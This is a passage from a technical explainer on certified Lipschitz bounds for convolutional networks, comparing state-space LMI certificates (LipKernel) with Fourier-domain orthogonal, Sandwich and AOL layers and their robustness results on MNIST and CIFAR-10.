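For kernels with one channel and two rows, one can calculate the loss. Let θ be the frequency of a wave pattern along the image rows, and let a(θ) and b(θ) be the factors by which the upper and lower kernel rows scale it. With a suitable frequency down the columns, the two contributions reinforce each other, so the true Lipschitz constant is the largest value of a(θ) + b(θ). Eliminating x₁ from the LMI, as in the earlier calculation for 2×2 kernels, shows that ρ² must be at least

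P₁·b(θ)² + P₁/(P₁ − 1)·a(θ)² for every θ.

P₂ causes no loss because it belongs to a one-dimensional problem along the rows. P₁, however, has to be a single number for all frequencies. If it could vary with θ, setting P₁ = 1 + a/b would reduce the expression to (a + b)² and make the bound exact.

Testing whether a Roesser model is stable raises the same difficulty. *On the solutions to complex parameter-dependent LMIs involved in the stability analysis* (2014) gives an exact test in which the matrix P depends on a complex parameter, and notes that this dependence makes the test computationally intractable.

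The LMI bound is still exact for a 2×2 kernel with one channel. Both a² and b² are then linear in cos θ, and the expression is convex in P₁, so the minimax theorem implies that the best single P₁ gives as tight a bound as choosing P₁ separately for each θ. This is why the LMI was exact for both 2×2 kernels examined earlier.

With a third column, the bound can be loose. One example is the kernel with upper row (1, 2, 1)/4 and lower row (1, −2, 1)/4. Its factors, a = cos²(θ/2) and b = sin²(θ/2), add up to 1 at every frequency, so the true constant is 1. For an image that is constant along each row, a = 1 and b = 0, and the LMI requires ρ² ≥ P₁/(P₁ − 1). For an image that alternates along each row, a = 0 and b = 1, and the LMI requires ρ² ≥ P₁. The smallest ρ that satisfies both conditions is √2, at P₁ = 2, which is 41 per cent above the true constant. Exchanging the two axes of the realization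 transposes its matrices and leaves the bound unchanged.

A different realization of the same kernel removes the loss. Let x₁ be a single number, as before, and let x₂ consist of two numbers, s and q. With v = (u + s)/2, the recursion is

next x₁ = (u − s)/2, next s = u, next q = v − x₁, y = (v + x₁ + q)/2.

With P₁ = 1, P₂ = diag(1/2, 1/2) and ρ = 1, the left side of the one-step inequality exceeds the right side by (v + x₁ − q)²/4, so the bound is 1. This realization and the compact one both have three state entries, but here q depends on x₁, whereas the compact realization always has A₂₁ = 0.

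This kernel was chosen to make the compact realization look bad. Gramlich and colleagues tested 100 random 3×3 kernels, and the compact realization's bound was on average only somewhat looser than the bound from their larger realization.

### Is there always an exact realization?

Every two-dimensional convolution kernel has a Roesser realization for which the LMI is exact. This follows from a theorem in Knese (2019), *Kummert's approach to realization on the bidisk*, about rational functions of two complex variables. If the norm of such a function never exceeds 1 on the bidisk, where both variables have absolute value below 1, the function has a finite contractive Roesser realization. Contractive means that the matrix [ A, B ; C, D ] has spectral norm at most 1, in which case the LMI holds with P = I and ρ = 1. A kernel divided by its Lipschitz constant satisfies the theorem's condition,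 with the two delays as its variables. The theorem allows complex matrices, but treating real and imaginary parts as separate states gives a real realization of at most twice the size.

The result builds on a theorem by Agler that covers all bounded analytic functions on the bidisk but may need infinitely many states. Knese uses a factorization theorem by Dritschel to get a finite number. Functions of one variable always have a finite contractive realization, by a classical result of Arov. *Contractive realization theory for the annulus and other intersections of discs* (2025) extends Arov's result to domains with holes.

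These realizations are closely related to sums of squares. Write d₁ and d₂ for the delays of one row and one column, as complex numbers of size 1. The storage terms before and after a step then cancel, and what remains of a certificate is an identity that writes ρ² − |G|² as a sum of squared magnitudes. For the 2×2 averaging kernel, the earlier certificate becomes

1 − |G|² = |1 − d₁|²·|1 + d₂|²/16 + |1 − d₂|²/4,

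and for the kernel above, the new realization gives

1 − |G|² = |1 + d₁|²·|1 − d₂²|²/16.

Both identities prove directly that the gain never exceeds 1.

The theorem does not give the number of states an exact realization needs, which limits its practical use. Bickel and Knese (2013), in *Canonical Agler Decompositions and Transfer Function Realizations*, describe Agler's original decomposition as non-constructive and credit later work by Ball, Sadosky and Vinnikov with a constructive method. Knese gives an algorithm for functions that preserve the norm, which correspond to orthogonal convolutions. Such a convolution with c input and c output channels has an exact realization with at most c·r₁ and c·r₂ complex state entries for the two axes, the same as the compact realization. For other kernels, experiments by Gramlich and colleagues suggest that their larger realization may be exact, but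 the theorem doesn't prove it.

An exact realization helps most when certifying a trained layer, because the SDP accepts any matrices A, B, C and D. LipKernel uses A₂₁ = 0 to compute P₂ before P₁, so switching to another realization would require a new parameterization. With the compact realization, a single layer built for ρ = 1 could use the three-column kernel above only if the kernel were scaled to 71 per cent of its original values.

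With three axes, some kernels have no exact realization at all. *Rational inner functions in the Schur-Agler class of the polydisk* (2010) reports that some norm-preserving rational functions of three variables have no norm-preserving realization. *What Hilbert spaces can tell us about bounded functions on the bidisk* (2009) gives a criterion for contractive realizations. A function has one exactly when its norm stays at most 1 for all commuting contractive matrices put in place of its variables. Consider a three-dimensional convolution with the six taps in

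d₁² + d₂² + d₃² − 2d₁d₂ − 2d₁d₃ − 2d₂d₃.

Its largest value over all frequencies is 5. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let e and g be unit vectors perpendicular to the plane and to each other. Replace each dₖ with the matrix that maps e to fₖ, each vector f in the plane to (f·fₖ)g, and g to zero. These matrices commute and are contractive, but the expression maps e to 6g. Therefore, no Roesser realization of this kernel can give an LMI bound below 6, which is 20 per cent above the true constant.

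### Finite images

The exact results above refer to signals of every length. On a short signal, zero padding lowers the true constant, but the bound stays the same. For example, the two-tap filter y[i] = (u[i] + u[i−1])/2 has an LMI bound of 1, but its true constant is below 1 when it acts on N samples with "same" zero padding (u[−1] = 0 and N outputs).

Multiplying the filter's matrix by its transpose on the left gives a map that replaces u[i] with (u[i−1] + 2u[i] + u[i+1])/4, except at the last position. This map multiplies a sine wave of frequency φ by cos²(φ/2). The wave sin((i+1)φ) has the required zero at i = −1. At the other end the map uses only u[N−2] + u[N−1], which fits the general rule if u[N] = −u[N−1]. The sine wave satisfies this when (N + ½)φ is a multiple of π. The lowest such frequency is φ = 2π/(2N+1), so the true Lipschitz constant is

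cos(π/(2N+1)).

With full padding there is one more output, and the same calculation gives cos(π/(2N+2)). The 2×2 averaging kernel applies this filter along both axes, so on an N×N image the factor enters twice:

| N | Two taps, "same" padding | Two taps, full padding | 2×2 averaging, "same" padding | LMI bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.866 | 0.655 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.883 | 1 |
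| 8 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1 |

For a long signal of length N, the two-tap bound is too high by about 1.2/N², which is negligible for a photograph. The gap matters more in the late layers of a classifier, where repeated pooling may have reduced the image to 4×4 positions. With circular padding, the bound is exact for this filter at every length because a constant signal passes through unchanged.

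### Activations

Pauli and colleagues compare the slope constraint to the way engineers in robust control treat a nonlinear component as an uncertainty. The resulting bound holds for every activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1, and for all biases, because the LMI does not contain them.

This can make it very loose for a particular network. The function

f(u) = max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0)

is the identity, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If each of the two units had a bias of 1, f would become max(u + 1, 0) − max(1 − u, 0), which has slope 2 for u between −1 and 1. The LMI can't distinguish the two networks, so its bound for the identity is 2. Composing the biased version ten times gives a slope of 2¹⁰ near zero, so the bound for ten copies of the identity is 1,024. No choice of multipliers or gain matrices can improve on this, because the slope constraint does not use the fact that one unit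 is always off when the other is on.

The cosine network is at the other end of the range, with a bound of 1 that is exact with ReLU and 7 per cent too high with tanh. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the constraint as stated loosens the bound by a factor of up to four per layer. Multiplying the sigmoid by four and dividing the next layer's weights by four removes this extra factor without changing what the network computes.

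### Joining the layers

Multiplying separate Lipschitz bounds can give a loose result because it allows for the input change to every layer being in the worst possible direction. Pauli and colleagues show this with a network of two fully connected layers, each with two inputs and two outputs. They draw a region containing every change in the hidden values that an input change of size 1 can cause, then use that region to bound the output change. The bound is 1 if the region is an ellipse and almost 2 if it is a circle, the only shape that a single Lipschitz bound can describe.

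The gain matrices allow the SDP to use ellipses. In the 18-layer fully connected residual network that Pauli and colleagues tested, the SDP for the whole network gave a bound of 13.6, while bounding each residual layer separately and multiplying the results gave 24.4.

Restricting the gain matrices loosens the bound, as in the earlier examples of maximum pooling and the layer that added outputs with alternating signs. Pauli and colleagues note that gain matrices relating different pixels would also remove the looseness due to finite images, but would make the LMIs much larger. They write that similar simplifications in control theory often loosen the bound only moderately. But that experience is with other systems, and the bound can be much looser when the last layers compare neighbouring pixels, as in the alternating sum, where it is 8 instead of 1.

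### All inputs or only those near the data

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can be too large for the purpose at hand. It describes the steepest place in the whole input space, including inputs that look nothing like an image, while the robustness of one prediction depends only on the network's behaviour nearby. For example, let

f(u) = 10·max(u, 0) − 10·max(u − 0.01, 0).

This function rises from 0 to 0.1 between u = 0 and u = 0.01 and is constant elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, and the SDP gives exactly this value because the weights are those of the cosine network up to signs and a factor of ten. Suppose a classifier assigns u to one of two classes depending on whether f(u) is above 0.05. Starting from u = 1, the class does not change until u falls to 0.005, a distance of 0.995, but the Lipschitz certificate guarantees only a distance of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

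To change this result, one would need a bound that holds only near the given input, not a tighter LMI. Around u = 1 both units stay active, so their slopes are fixed at 1 and cancel. A local bound can use this fact, but it requires a separate calculation for each input, so it loses the main convenience of a Lipschitz bound, that one number works for all inputs. Training with a built-in bound also reduces the problem, because it prevents the network from being very steep anywhere.

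### What a numerical search can measure

A numerical search gives only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. If the certified bound is U and the search finds L, then U is too high by a factor of at most U/L. It is unknown how much of this factor comes from the certificate and how much from an incomplete search.

In the last example, a search that starts at u = 1 and follows the gradient would find a gradient of zero, stop, and return L = 0, even though U = 10 is exact. Real networks have far more dimensions in which a search can miss a steep region, and a search that starts from data and stays close to it measures local steepness at best.

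The comparison is conclusive only when the upper bound is close to the lower bound found by search. For the fully connected residual network with an upper bound of 13.64, the search by Pauli and colleagues reached 13.32. The SDP bound is therefore at most 2.4 per cent too high, and the search result is also close to the true constant. For an 18-layer convolutional residual network, the upper bound was 101.4 and the search reached 15.3. The true constant could be close to either number, so the upper bound could be nearly tight or more than six times too high.

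A smaller certified bound from another method is better evidence that a bound is loose, because the true constant cannot exceed the smaller bound. On the 14×14 digits, the state-space SDP of Gramlich and colleagues gave 23.9 and LipSDP gave 12.0 for the same network. The true constant is therefore at most 12.0, so the state-space bound was at least about 1.99 times the true constant. Both methods use the same kind of slope constraint, so most of this difference must come from how the state-space method treats the convolutions and the step to the fully connected layers.

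The true Lipschitz constant of a single linear convolution, over all image sizes, is the peak of its frequency response. One can compute this peak on a fine grid of frequencies, without a search, and compare it with the LMI bound.

### Unused budget

A network built for a bound ρ may also have a true constant below ρ because training never raised it to ρ. This gap is not caused by a weakness in the inequality. For the earlier two-tap layer, which was built for ρ = 1 but has a true constant of 0.71, solving the SDP for a better P would give the true value to any accuracy.

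Running the estimation SDP on the finished network therefore separates the two effects. The difference between ρ and the new bound is unused budget, and the difference between the new bound and the true constant is looseness in the inequality. In the heartbeat classifiers built for ρ = 50, the SDP reduced the bound to 45.3 on average while a search reached 15.1, so unused budget that the SDP could detect accounts for only a small part of the gap.

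Unused budget and loose inequalities also have different remedies. Re-certifying the network recovers unused budget, and a designer can also train the network with a loss that rewards a larger gap between the top two scores, so that it uses more of the budget. Neither step tightens a loose inequality. Tightening it requires another realization, less restricted gain matrices, or a more detailed description of the activations, and the last two enlarge the SDP.

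## Choosing between state-space and Fourier-domain layers

The state-space LMI uses the same matrices for every spatial frequency, which is one reason its bounds can be loose. Under circular padding, a designer can instead treat each frequency separately and set exactly how much the layer amplifies it. The drawback is that the kernel generally covers the whole image.

### One small matrix per frequency

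A circular convolution with c input and c output channels corresponds to one c×c matrix per frequency. In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter make each of these matrices unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal. They start from a free kernel θ, which the optimizer can change without restriction:

1. Take the Fourier transforms of the input and of θ. This gives a vector û and a matrix Θ at every frequency.
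2. Compute S = Θ − Θ*, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose.
3. Multiply û by Q = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.
4. Transform the results back into an image.

The third step is the Cayley transform from the earlier sections, without the matrix Z and with complex entries. As before, the inverse always exists and Q*Q = I, so each Q preserves the norm of the vector it multiplies. The Fourier transform also preserves norms when suitably scaled, so the whole layer does too. The output is real even though the calculation uses complex numbers.

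The rectangular Cayley transform still preserves the norm if the layer has more output than input channels. If it has fewer, no linear map can preserve the norm, because some nonzero inputs must map to zero, and the layer only guarantees that the norm doesn't grow. Trockman and Kolter measured the ratio of output to input norm for layers of a trained network in single precision. The ratio stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001 where the number of channels did not decrease.

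### Why the kernel fills the image

A one-channel signal of length 8 shows what the construction does to a short kernel. Let θ have a single tap of 2/3 at a delay of one position. At frequency ω its transform is (2/3)e^(−jω), with j the imaginary unit, so S = −(4/3)j·sin ω and

Q = (1 + (4/3)j·sin ω) / (1 − (4/3)j·sin ω).

The numerator and denominator are complex conjugates, so Q has size 1 at every frequency. Engineers call this an all-pass filter, since it shifts waves but doesn't change their strength. Transforming Q back gives these taps:

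| Delay | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.21 | −0.59 | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.15 |

The squares of the taps add up to 1 because a single 1 in the input has norm 1. One free tap produces eight nonzero taps. On longer signals, the taps roughly halve with each further step from the centre but do not reach zero.

No choice of θ avoids this unless the filter is a pure delay. Suppose a norm-preserving one-channel kernel has a first nonzero tap a and a last nonzero tap b, d positions apart, and that 2d is less than the signal length. Two inputs that each contain a single 1, placed d positions apart, are perpendicular, and their outputs must be too, because a linear map that preserves norms also preserves right angles. But the outputs are two copies of the kernel that overlap only where the b of one meets the a of the other, so their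 inner product is ab, which is not zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero tap, equal to 1 or −1. The same argument works for images if one orders the taps row by row.

The taps are also specific to one signal length. A wave with frequency 3π/8 does not complete a whole number of cycles in eight positions, and an ordinary convolution that applied the eight taps above to longer signals would amplify it by a factor of 1.18. Changing the length safely requires recomputing Q from θ at the new frequencies.

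### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer combines the frequency-by-frequency calculation with the LMI. Their formula for fully connected layers, W = √2·Γ⁻¹VᵀL_in with L = √2·UΓ, also describes a layer whose input h has already been multiplied by the previous layer's L:

h_out = √2·UΓσ(√2·Γ⁻¹Vᵀh + b).

The activation sits between two linear maps, hence the name. To see that this layer has Lipschitz bound 1, let Δy be the change after the activation and write q = VΓΔy. The slope constraint gives ‖ΓΔy‖² ≤ √2·qᵀΔh, and UᵀU + VᵀV = I gives ‖Δh_out‖² = 2‖ΓΔy‖² − 2‖q‖². Together they imply

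‖Δh_out‖² ≤ 2√2·qᵀΔh − 2‖q‖² = ‖Δh‖² − ‖Δh − √2·q‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖².

For a convolution, Wang and Manchester compute U and V separately at each frequency and use the same Γ at every pixel. The layer multiplies by Vᵀ in the frequency domain, transforms back to the image domain to apply the activation, then returns to the frequency domain to multiply by U. Both multiplications are circular convolutions whose kernels generally cover the whole image.

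The gain matrix LᵀL = 2ΓUᵀUΓ then differs between frequencies, whereas the state-space method must weight all pixels equally. The earlier example of a layer that adds 16 outputs with alternating signs shows the benefit. When that layer followed the linear filter y[i] = u[i] + u[i−1], the state-space bound was 8. With circular padding, every input enters the sum twice with opposite signs, so the result is always zero. A gain matrix that weights only the alternating wave certifies a bound of 0, because the filter removes that wave.

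### Short kernels that need no Fourier transform

With two or more channels, a short kernel can preserve the norm without being a pure delay. Let P = ½·[ 1, 1 ; 1, 1 ] and consider

y[i] = Pu[i] + (I − P)u[i−1].

P extracts what the two channels have in common, and I − P extracts their difference. These parts are perpendicular, and the layer only delays one of them, so the norm stays the same. Li and colleagues introduced BCOP (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization) in 2019 to combine such projections into larger kernels. Trockman and Kolter describe a k×k kernel in BCOP as the product of one orthogonal matrix and 2(k − 1) projections. BCOP cannot represent every orthogonal convolution, but its output is an ordinary kernel. With zero padding, that kernel still has Lipschitz bound 1, although it no longer preserves the norm of signals near the border.

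Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, also use ordinary kernels. AOL divides an unconstrained kernel by an upper bound on its norm, rather than enforcing exact orthogonality. For a single channel, it multiplies the kernel tap by tap with every shifted copy of itself, adds up the products for each shift, and sums the absolute values of the results to get a total D. The kernel's squared gain at any frequency is the sum of the same results without the absolute values, each multiplied by a complex number of modulus 1, so it cannot exceed D. Dividing the kernel by √D therefore gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. With several channels, D is a diagonal matrix, and the proof uses diagonal dominance, as LipKernel does for Γ.

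Three kernels from the range of possible cases show how tight this is:

| Kernel | True gain | AOL bound | LMI bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Rows (1, 2, 1)/4 and (1, −2, 1)/4 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| One axis, (1, 1, −1, 1) | 2.66 | 2.83 | 2.66 |

The LMI bounds for images in the table use the compact realization, which gives a looser bound than AOL on the second kernel. Along one axis, the LMI bound is exact, while AOL's is 6 per cent too high for the third kernel. For a single linear layer, then, the LMI bound isn't always tighter than AOL's, which takes much less computation. The LMI's main advantage comes from how it joins layers.

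### Exact layers and inexact networks

An orthogonal layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but a chain of such layers can have a much smaller one. For the cosine network with both weight matrices divided by √2, the constant is at most 1/2.

The absolute value shows what this costs during training. With two ReLU units,

|u| = max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0).

The weight matrices (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1) each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2, although the function |u| has Lipschitz constant 1. No other weights give a smaller product, because each of the two paths must contribute a slope of size 1. If both layers must have norm at most 1, this network can represent at most |u|/2.

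The LMI removes the restriction. With Λ = I, ρ = 1 and X₁ = [ 1, 1 ; 1, 1 ], its quadratic form is (Δu − Δy₁ + Δy₂)², so it certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the original weights. Orthogonal layers can also represent |u| with a different activation. MaxMin, which is GroupSort with groups of two, sorts the pair (u, −u)/√2 into (|u|, −|u|)/√2, and the final weights (1, −1)/√2 turn this into |u|. Brau and colleagues mention residual layers as a third remedy. Networks of 1-Lipschitz residual layers with ReLU can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded set.

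The comparison depends heavily on the activation. ReLU discards part of the signal, and only the LMI can compensate by allowing larger weights. MaxMin preserves the norm, so a chain of orthogonal layers with MaxMin also preserves the norm of gradients during backpropagation, as long as no layer has more outputs than inputs. LipKernel has no such guarantee, and a poor choice of its free variables can leave the network's Lipschitz constant below the allowed bound ρ. Trockman and Kolter found MaxMin more effective than ReLU in their networks.

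### Padding, image size, stride and pooling

In practice the requirements of an application can settle the choice before accuracy does.

| | LipKernel | Orthogonal, Fourier domain | Sandwich | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | zero or circular | circular | circular | zero or circular |
| Final kernel | short | whole image | two of whole-image size | short |
| New image size | same kernel | recompute | recompute | same kernel |
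| Pooling | part of the layer's LMI | separate layer | not treated by Wang and Manchester | separate layer |

Trockman and Kolter expect circular padding to do little harm when the objects are near the centre of the image. It is less suitable for a camera on a vehicle, where the left and right edges show different parts of the scene, or for a time signal whose end is unrelated to its beginning. Pauli and colleagues point out that their one-dimensional layers can process an endless signal. A layer that needs the Fourier transform of the complete signal cannot do this.

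Some reported limits apply only to particular implementations. Pauli and colleagues note that the Sandwich implementation accepts only images whose side length is a power of two, but the mathematics works for any length. They also write that AOL does not support strided convolutions. However, one could add a stride by computing an AOL layer with stride 1 and discarding outputs, which cannot raise the layer's norm, or by grouping the pixels into patches before applying the layer.

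An orthogonal layer can't skip outputs, because skipping them would lose part of the signal. Trockman and Kolter therefore use the patch method for stride 2 and halve the kernel width. Their residual networks also use average pooling, with the output multiplied by the window's width to make up for the averaging. The width of the free kernel θ does not affect the computation, because Q covers the whole image. In their tests, 5×5 kernels gave higher accuracy than 3×3, while 7×7 and 9×9 were slightly worse.

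### The comparison on handwritten digits

Pauli and colleagues compared the methods on 32×32 MNIST images. Their first architecture has two convolutions with 4×4 kernels, stride 2, and 16 and 32 output channels, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 outputs. All networks used ReLU and trained for 20 epochs, and the results are averages over three random initializations. "Search" is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a numerical search found. The attacks use projected gradient descent with perturbations of Euclidean size 1, 2 or 3.

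| Network | ρ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Search | Attacked, size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 99.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 221.7 | 69.5% | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 0.960 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 60.4% |
| Sandwich | 1 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 0.914 | 90.5% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
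| LipKernel | 1 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% | 0.952 | 88.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 1.744 | 89.1% | 66.0% | 58.2% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 95.4% | 1.703 | 93.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| LipKernel | 2 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 1.703 | 89.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Orthogonal | 4 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 88.6% | 2.894 | 89.6% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
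| Sandwich | 4 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 2.969 | 92.5% | 63.3% | 54.0% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 3.110 | 88.6% | 49.6% | 39.7% |

The second architecture replaces the stride with 2×2 average pooling after each convolution. Here the baseline is AOL:

| Network | ρ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Search | Attacked, size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
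|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 148.0 | 73.2% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| AOL | 1 | 88.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.926 | 70.6% | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% | 0.759 | 77.3% | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| AOL | 2 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 85.9% | 80.4% | 1.718 | 75.8% | 46.6% | 38.1% |
| LipKernel | 2 | 94.9% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 77.8% | 1.312 | 80.9% | 53.8% | 45.8% |
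| AOL | 4 | 95.9% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 76.3% | 2.939 | 78.2% | 37.0% | 29.6% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% | 2.455 | 80.0% | 36.8% | 29.0% |

Pauli and colleagues conclude that LipKernel is more expressive than the orthogonal and AOL networks and significantly more robust at ρ = 1 and ρ = 2. The clean accuracies support the claim of greater expressiveness, with LipKernel ahead in every comparison. However, its lead over the orthogonal network falls from 2.0 percentage points at ρ = 1 to 0.1 at ρ = 4, or about ten of the 10,000 test images.

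The claim about robustness holds at ρ = 1 but only partly at ρ = 2. At ρ = 2, LipKernel's certified accuracy is 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points higher than the orthogonal network's, and the two networks' accuracies under attack differ by less than a point. AOL has higher certified accuracy than LipKernel at the two larger radii, by 2.6 points at 108/255.

Sandwich has higher accuracy than LipKernel in all 21 figures. The paper describes LipKernel's accuracy as comparable but slightly lower. That fits the certified accuracies, which differ by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but not the result under the largest attack at ρ = 4, where the difference is 14.3 points. Sandwich's frequency-dependent gain matrices and larger kernels could both contribute to its lead, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

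A designer chooses ρ freely, so comparing methods at the same ρ can mislead. A fairer test gives each method its best ρ at each radius:

| Certified at | Orthogonal | Sandwich | LipKernel | AOL, pooled | LipKernel, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 97.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| 72/255 | 94.4% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 108/255 | 91.8% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 80.4% | 77.8% |

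LipKernel's lead over the orthogonal network is now between 0.1 and 1.8 points, compared with 2.7 to 4.3 points at ρ = 1. It beats AOL at two radii and loses to it at the largest. Only three values of ρ were available for each method, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between initializations, so the smallest differences mean little. All the networks also use ReLU, which puts the orthogonal network at a disadvantage that MaxMin might reduce.

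The attacked accuracies should be read with more caution. The unconstrained network in the first table keeps 59.6 per cent accuracy at size 3, more than any of the networks with ρ = 4, even though the search found a ratio of 221.7 for it. Its accuracy also falls by only 2.3 points between sizes 2 and 3. This suggests that the attack often missed harmful perturbations, perhaps because the loss gradient is close to zero when a network is very confident. Because an attacked accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, LipKernel's 39.7 per cent at ρ = 4 proves that the network is vulnerable at that distance, but the higher figures of the others do not prove that they are more robust.

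With pooling, the search values for LipKernel are well below ρ, at 0.759, 1.312 and 2.455, while AOL's are closer to it. The gap could come from unused budget, a loose certificate or an incomplete search. If the search values were the true constants, tight certificates would enlarge LipKernel's radii at ρ = 2 by 52 per cent and AOL's by 16 per cent. That would fit the results at ρ = 2, where LipKernel does better under attack but AOL certifies more images at the larger radii. Pauli and colleagues also plot clean accuracy against the search value. This makes a method with a loose certificate look better than it should, because users can certify predictions only with ρ or another proven bound.

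For a small network on fixed-size images, these results favour Sandwich if circular padding is acceptable. LipKernel is the better choice when the network has to use ordinary short kernels, and its inference is far faster. The experiment does not include BCOP, which also produces short kernels.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Colour photographs are much harder to certify than digits. In 2021 Trockman and Kolter compared their layer with several others on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network from earlier work on certification and MaxMin activations. The figures are averages over five runs:

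| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, Fourier domain | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| The same, with ρ = 0.85 | 74.4% | 60.0% |
| BCOP | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Orthogonalized reshaped kernel | 74.5% | 57.5% |
| Spectral normalization | 71.7% | 55.7% |

The reshaped-kernel method arranges all taps in one matrix and makes that matrix orthogonal. The resulting convolution has a bounded norm but is not orthogonal. The method still comes within two points of the orthogonal layer with ρ = 1, so exact orthogonality contributed little here. Trockman and Kolter suggest that control over the Lipschitz constant may matter more, and that orthogonality might show its advantage only in deeper networks. Tripling the number of channels and using 5×5 kernels raised certified accuracy to 61.1 per cent, but residual networks did not improve it.

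At the same radius, the orthogonal network was 65.1 per cent accurate under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 59.2 and 65.1 per cent. This range is much narrower than the MNIST results allow, because the certified radii and attack sizes there don't overlap.

Certified accuracy has since risen considerably. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 81.6 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its network BRONet-L, with 70.6, 57.2 and 42.5 per cent certified at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Its layers also work in the Fourier domain but replace the Cayley transform with a reflection,

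Q = I − 2Θ(Θ*Θ)⁻¹Θ*.

This matrix reverses every vector in the column span of Θ and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. Θ needs fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible Θ would always give Q = −I. Having fewer columns also makes the matrix to invert smaller than c×c.

Some of the progress comes from changes to the loss and the training data, so results from different papers do not isolate the effect of a layer. The 2025 network uses a new loss, which reduces the reward for increasing a classification margin that is already large enough. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated training images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points in some work, and that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points.

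These certificates limit the Euclidean size of a perturbation, so they are weak against small changes to every pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 is a perturbation of Euclidean size 111/255. This is slightly above the largest radius reported for BRONet-L, so its Euclidean certificate covers at most 42.5 per cent of images against such changes. In the same comparison, STAPS, which trains directly for a limit on the change to each value, certifies 62.7 per cent of images with 79.8 per cent clean accuracy. BRONet-L classifies 68.8 per cent correctly when attacked within the same limit on each value, so many images without a sufficient certificate may be robust.

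*LipNeXt* (2026) claims the best certified results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, with networks of up to billions of parameters. As Brau and colleagues describe it, each layer multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts channels by fixed amounts, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The two-channel example with P is such a layer, in which R separates the common part from the difference and the shift delays the difference. LipNeXt describes itself as free of convolutions, since it learns R but no kernel. The optimizer keeps R orthogonal during training, so the method needs neither a Fourier transform nor a formula such as Cayley's. Training uses a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the bound is valid then depends on the arithmetic throughout training.

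Orthogonal convolutions have also become practical at this scale. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of published 1-Lipschitz layers, reports a slowdown of about 10 per cent compared with unconstrained convolutions on benchmarks such as ImageNet. The two approaches also share some tools. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) includes the rectangular Cayley transform from the one-dimensional state-space networks among its methods for constructing orthogonal matrices.

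Nobody appears to have published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for networks built from state-space layers. Pauli and colleagues report accuracy for LipKernel only on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers in their work on estimation were ordinary networks trained with weight decay. The table of constructions that Brau and colleagues compiled in October 2026 includes Sandwich and AOL but no state-space layer.

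## What the computation costs and how it grows

Networks for colour photographs have more layers and far more channels than the digit classifiers on which Pauli and colleagues tested LipKernel. Whether state-space layers are practical for these larger networks depends on how the amount of computation grows. The example used here is one layer with c = 64 input channels and c = 64 output channels, a k×k kernel with k = 3, and an N×N image with N = 32.

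### Three ways to write the same layer

| Form | Number of matrices | Rows in each | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz matrix T | 1 | 65,536 | cN² rows |
| Layer LMI | 1 | 384 | 2ck rows |
| Fourier domain | 544 | 64 | about N²/2 matrices with c rows |

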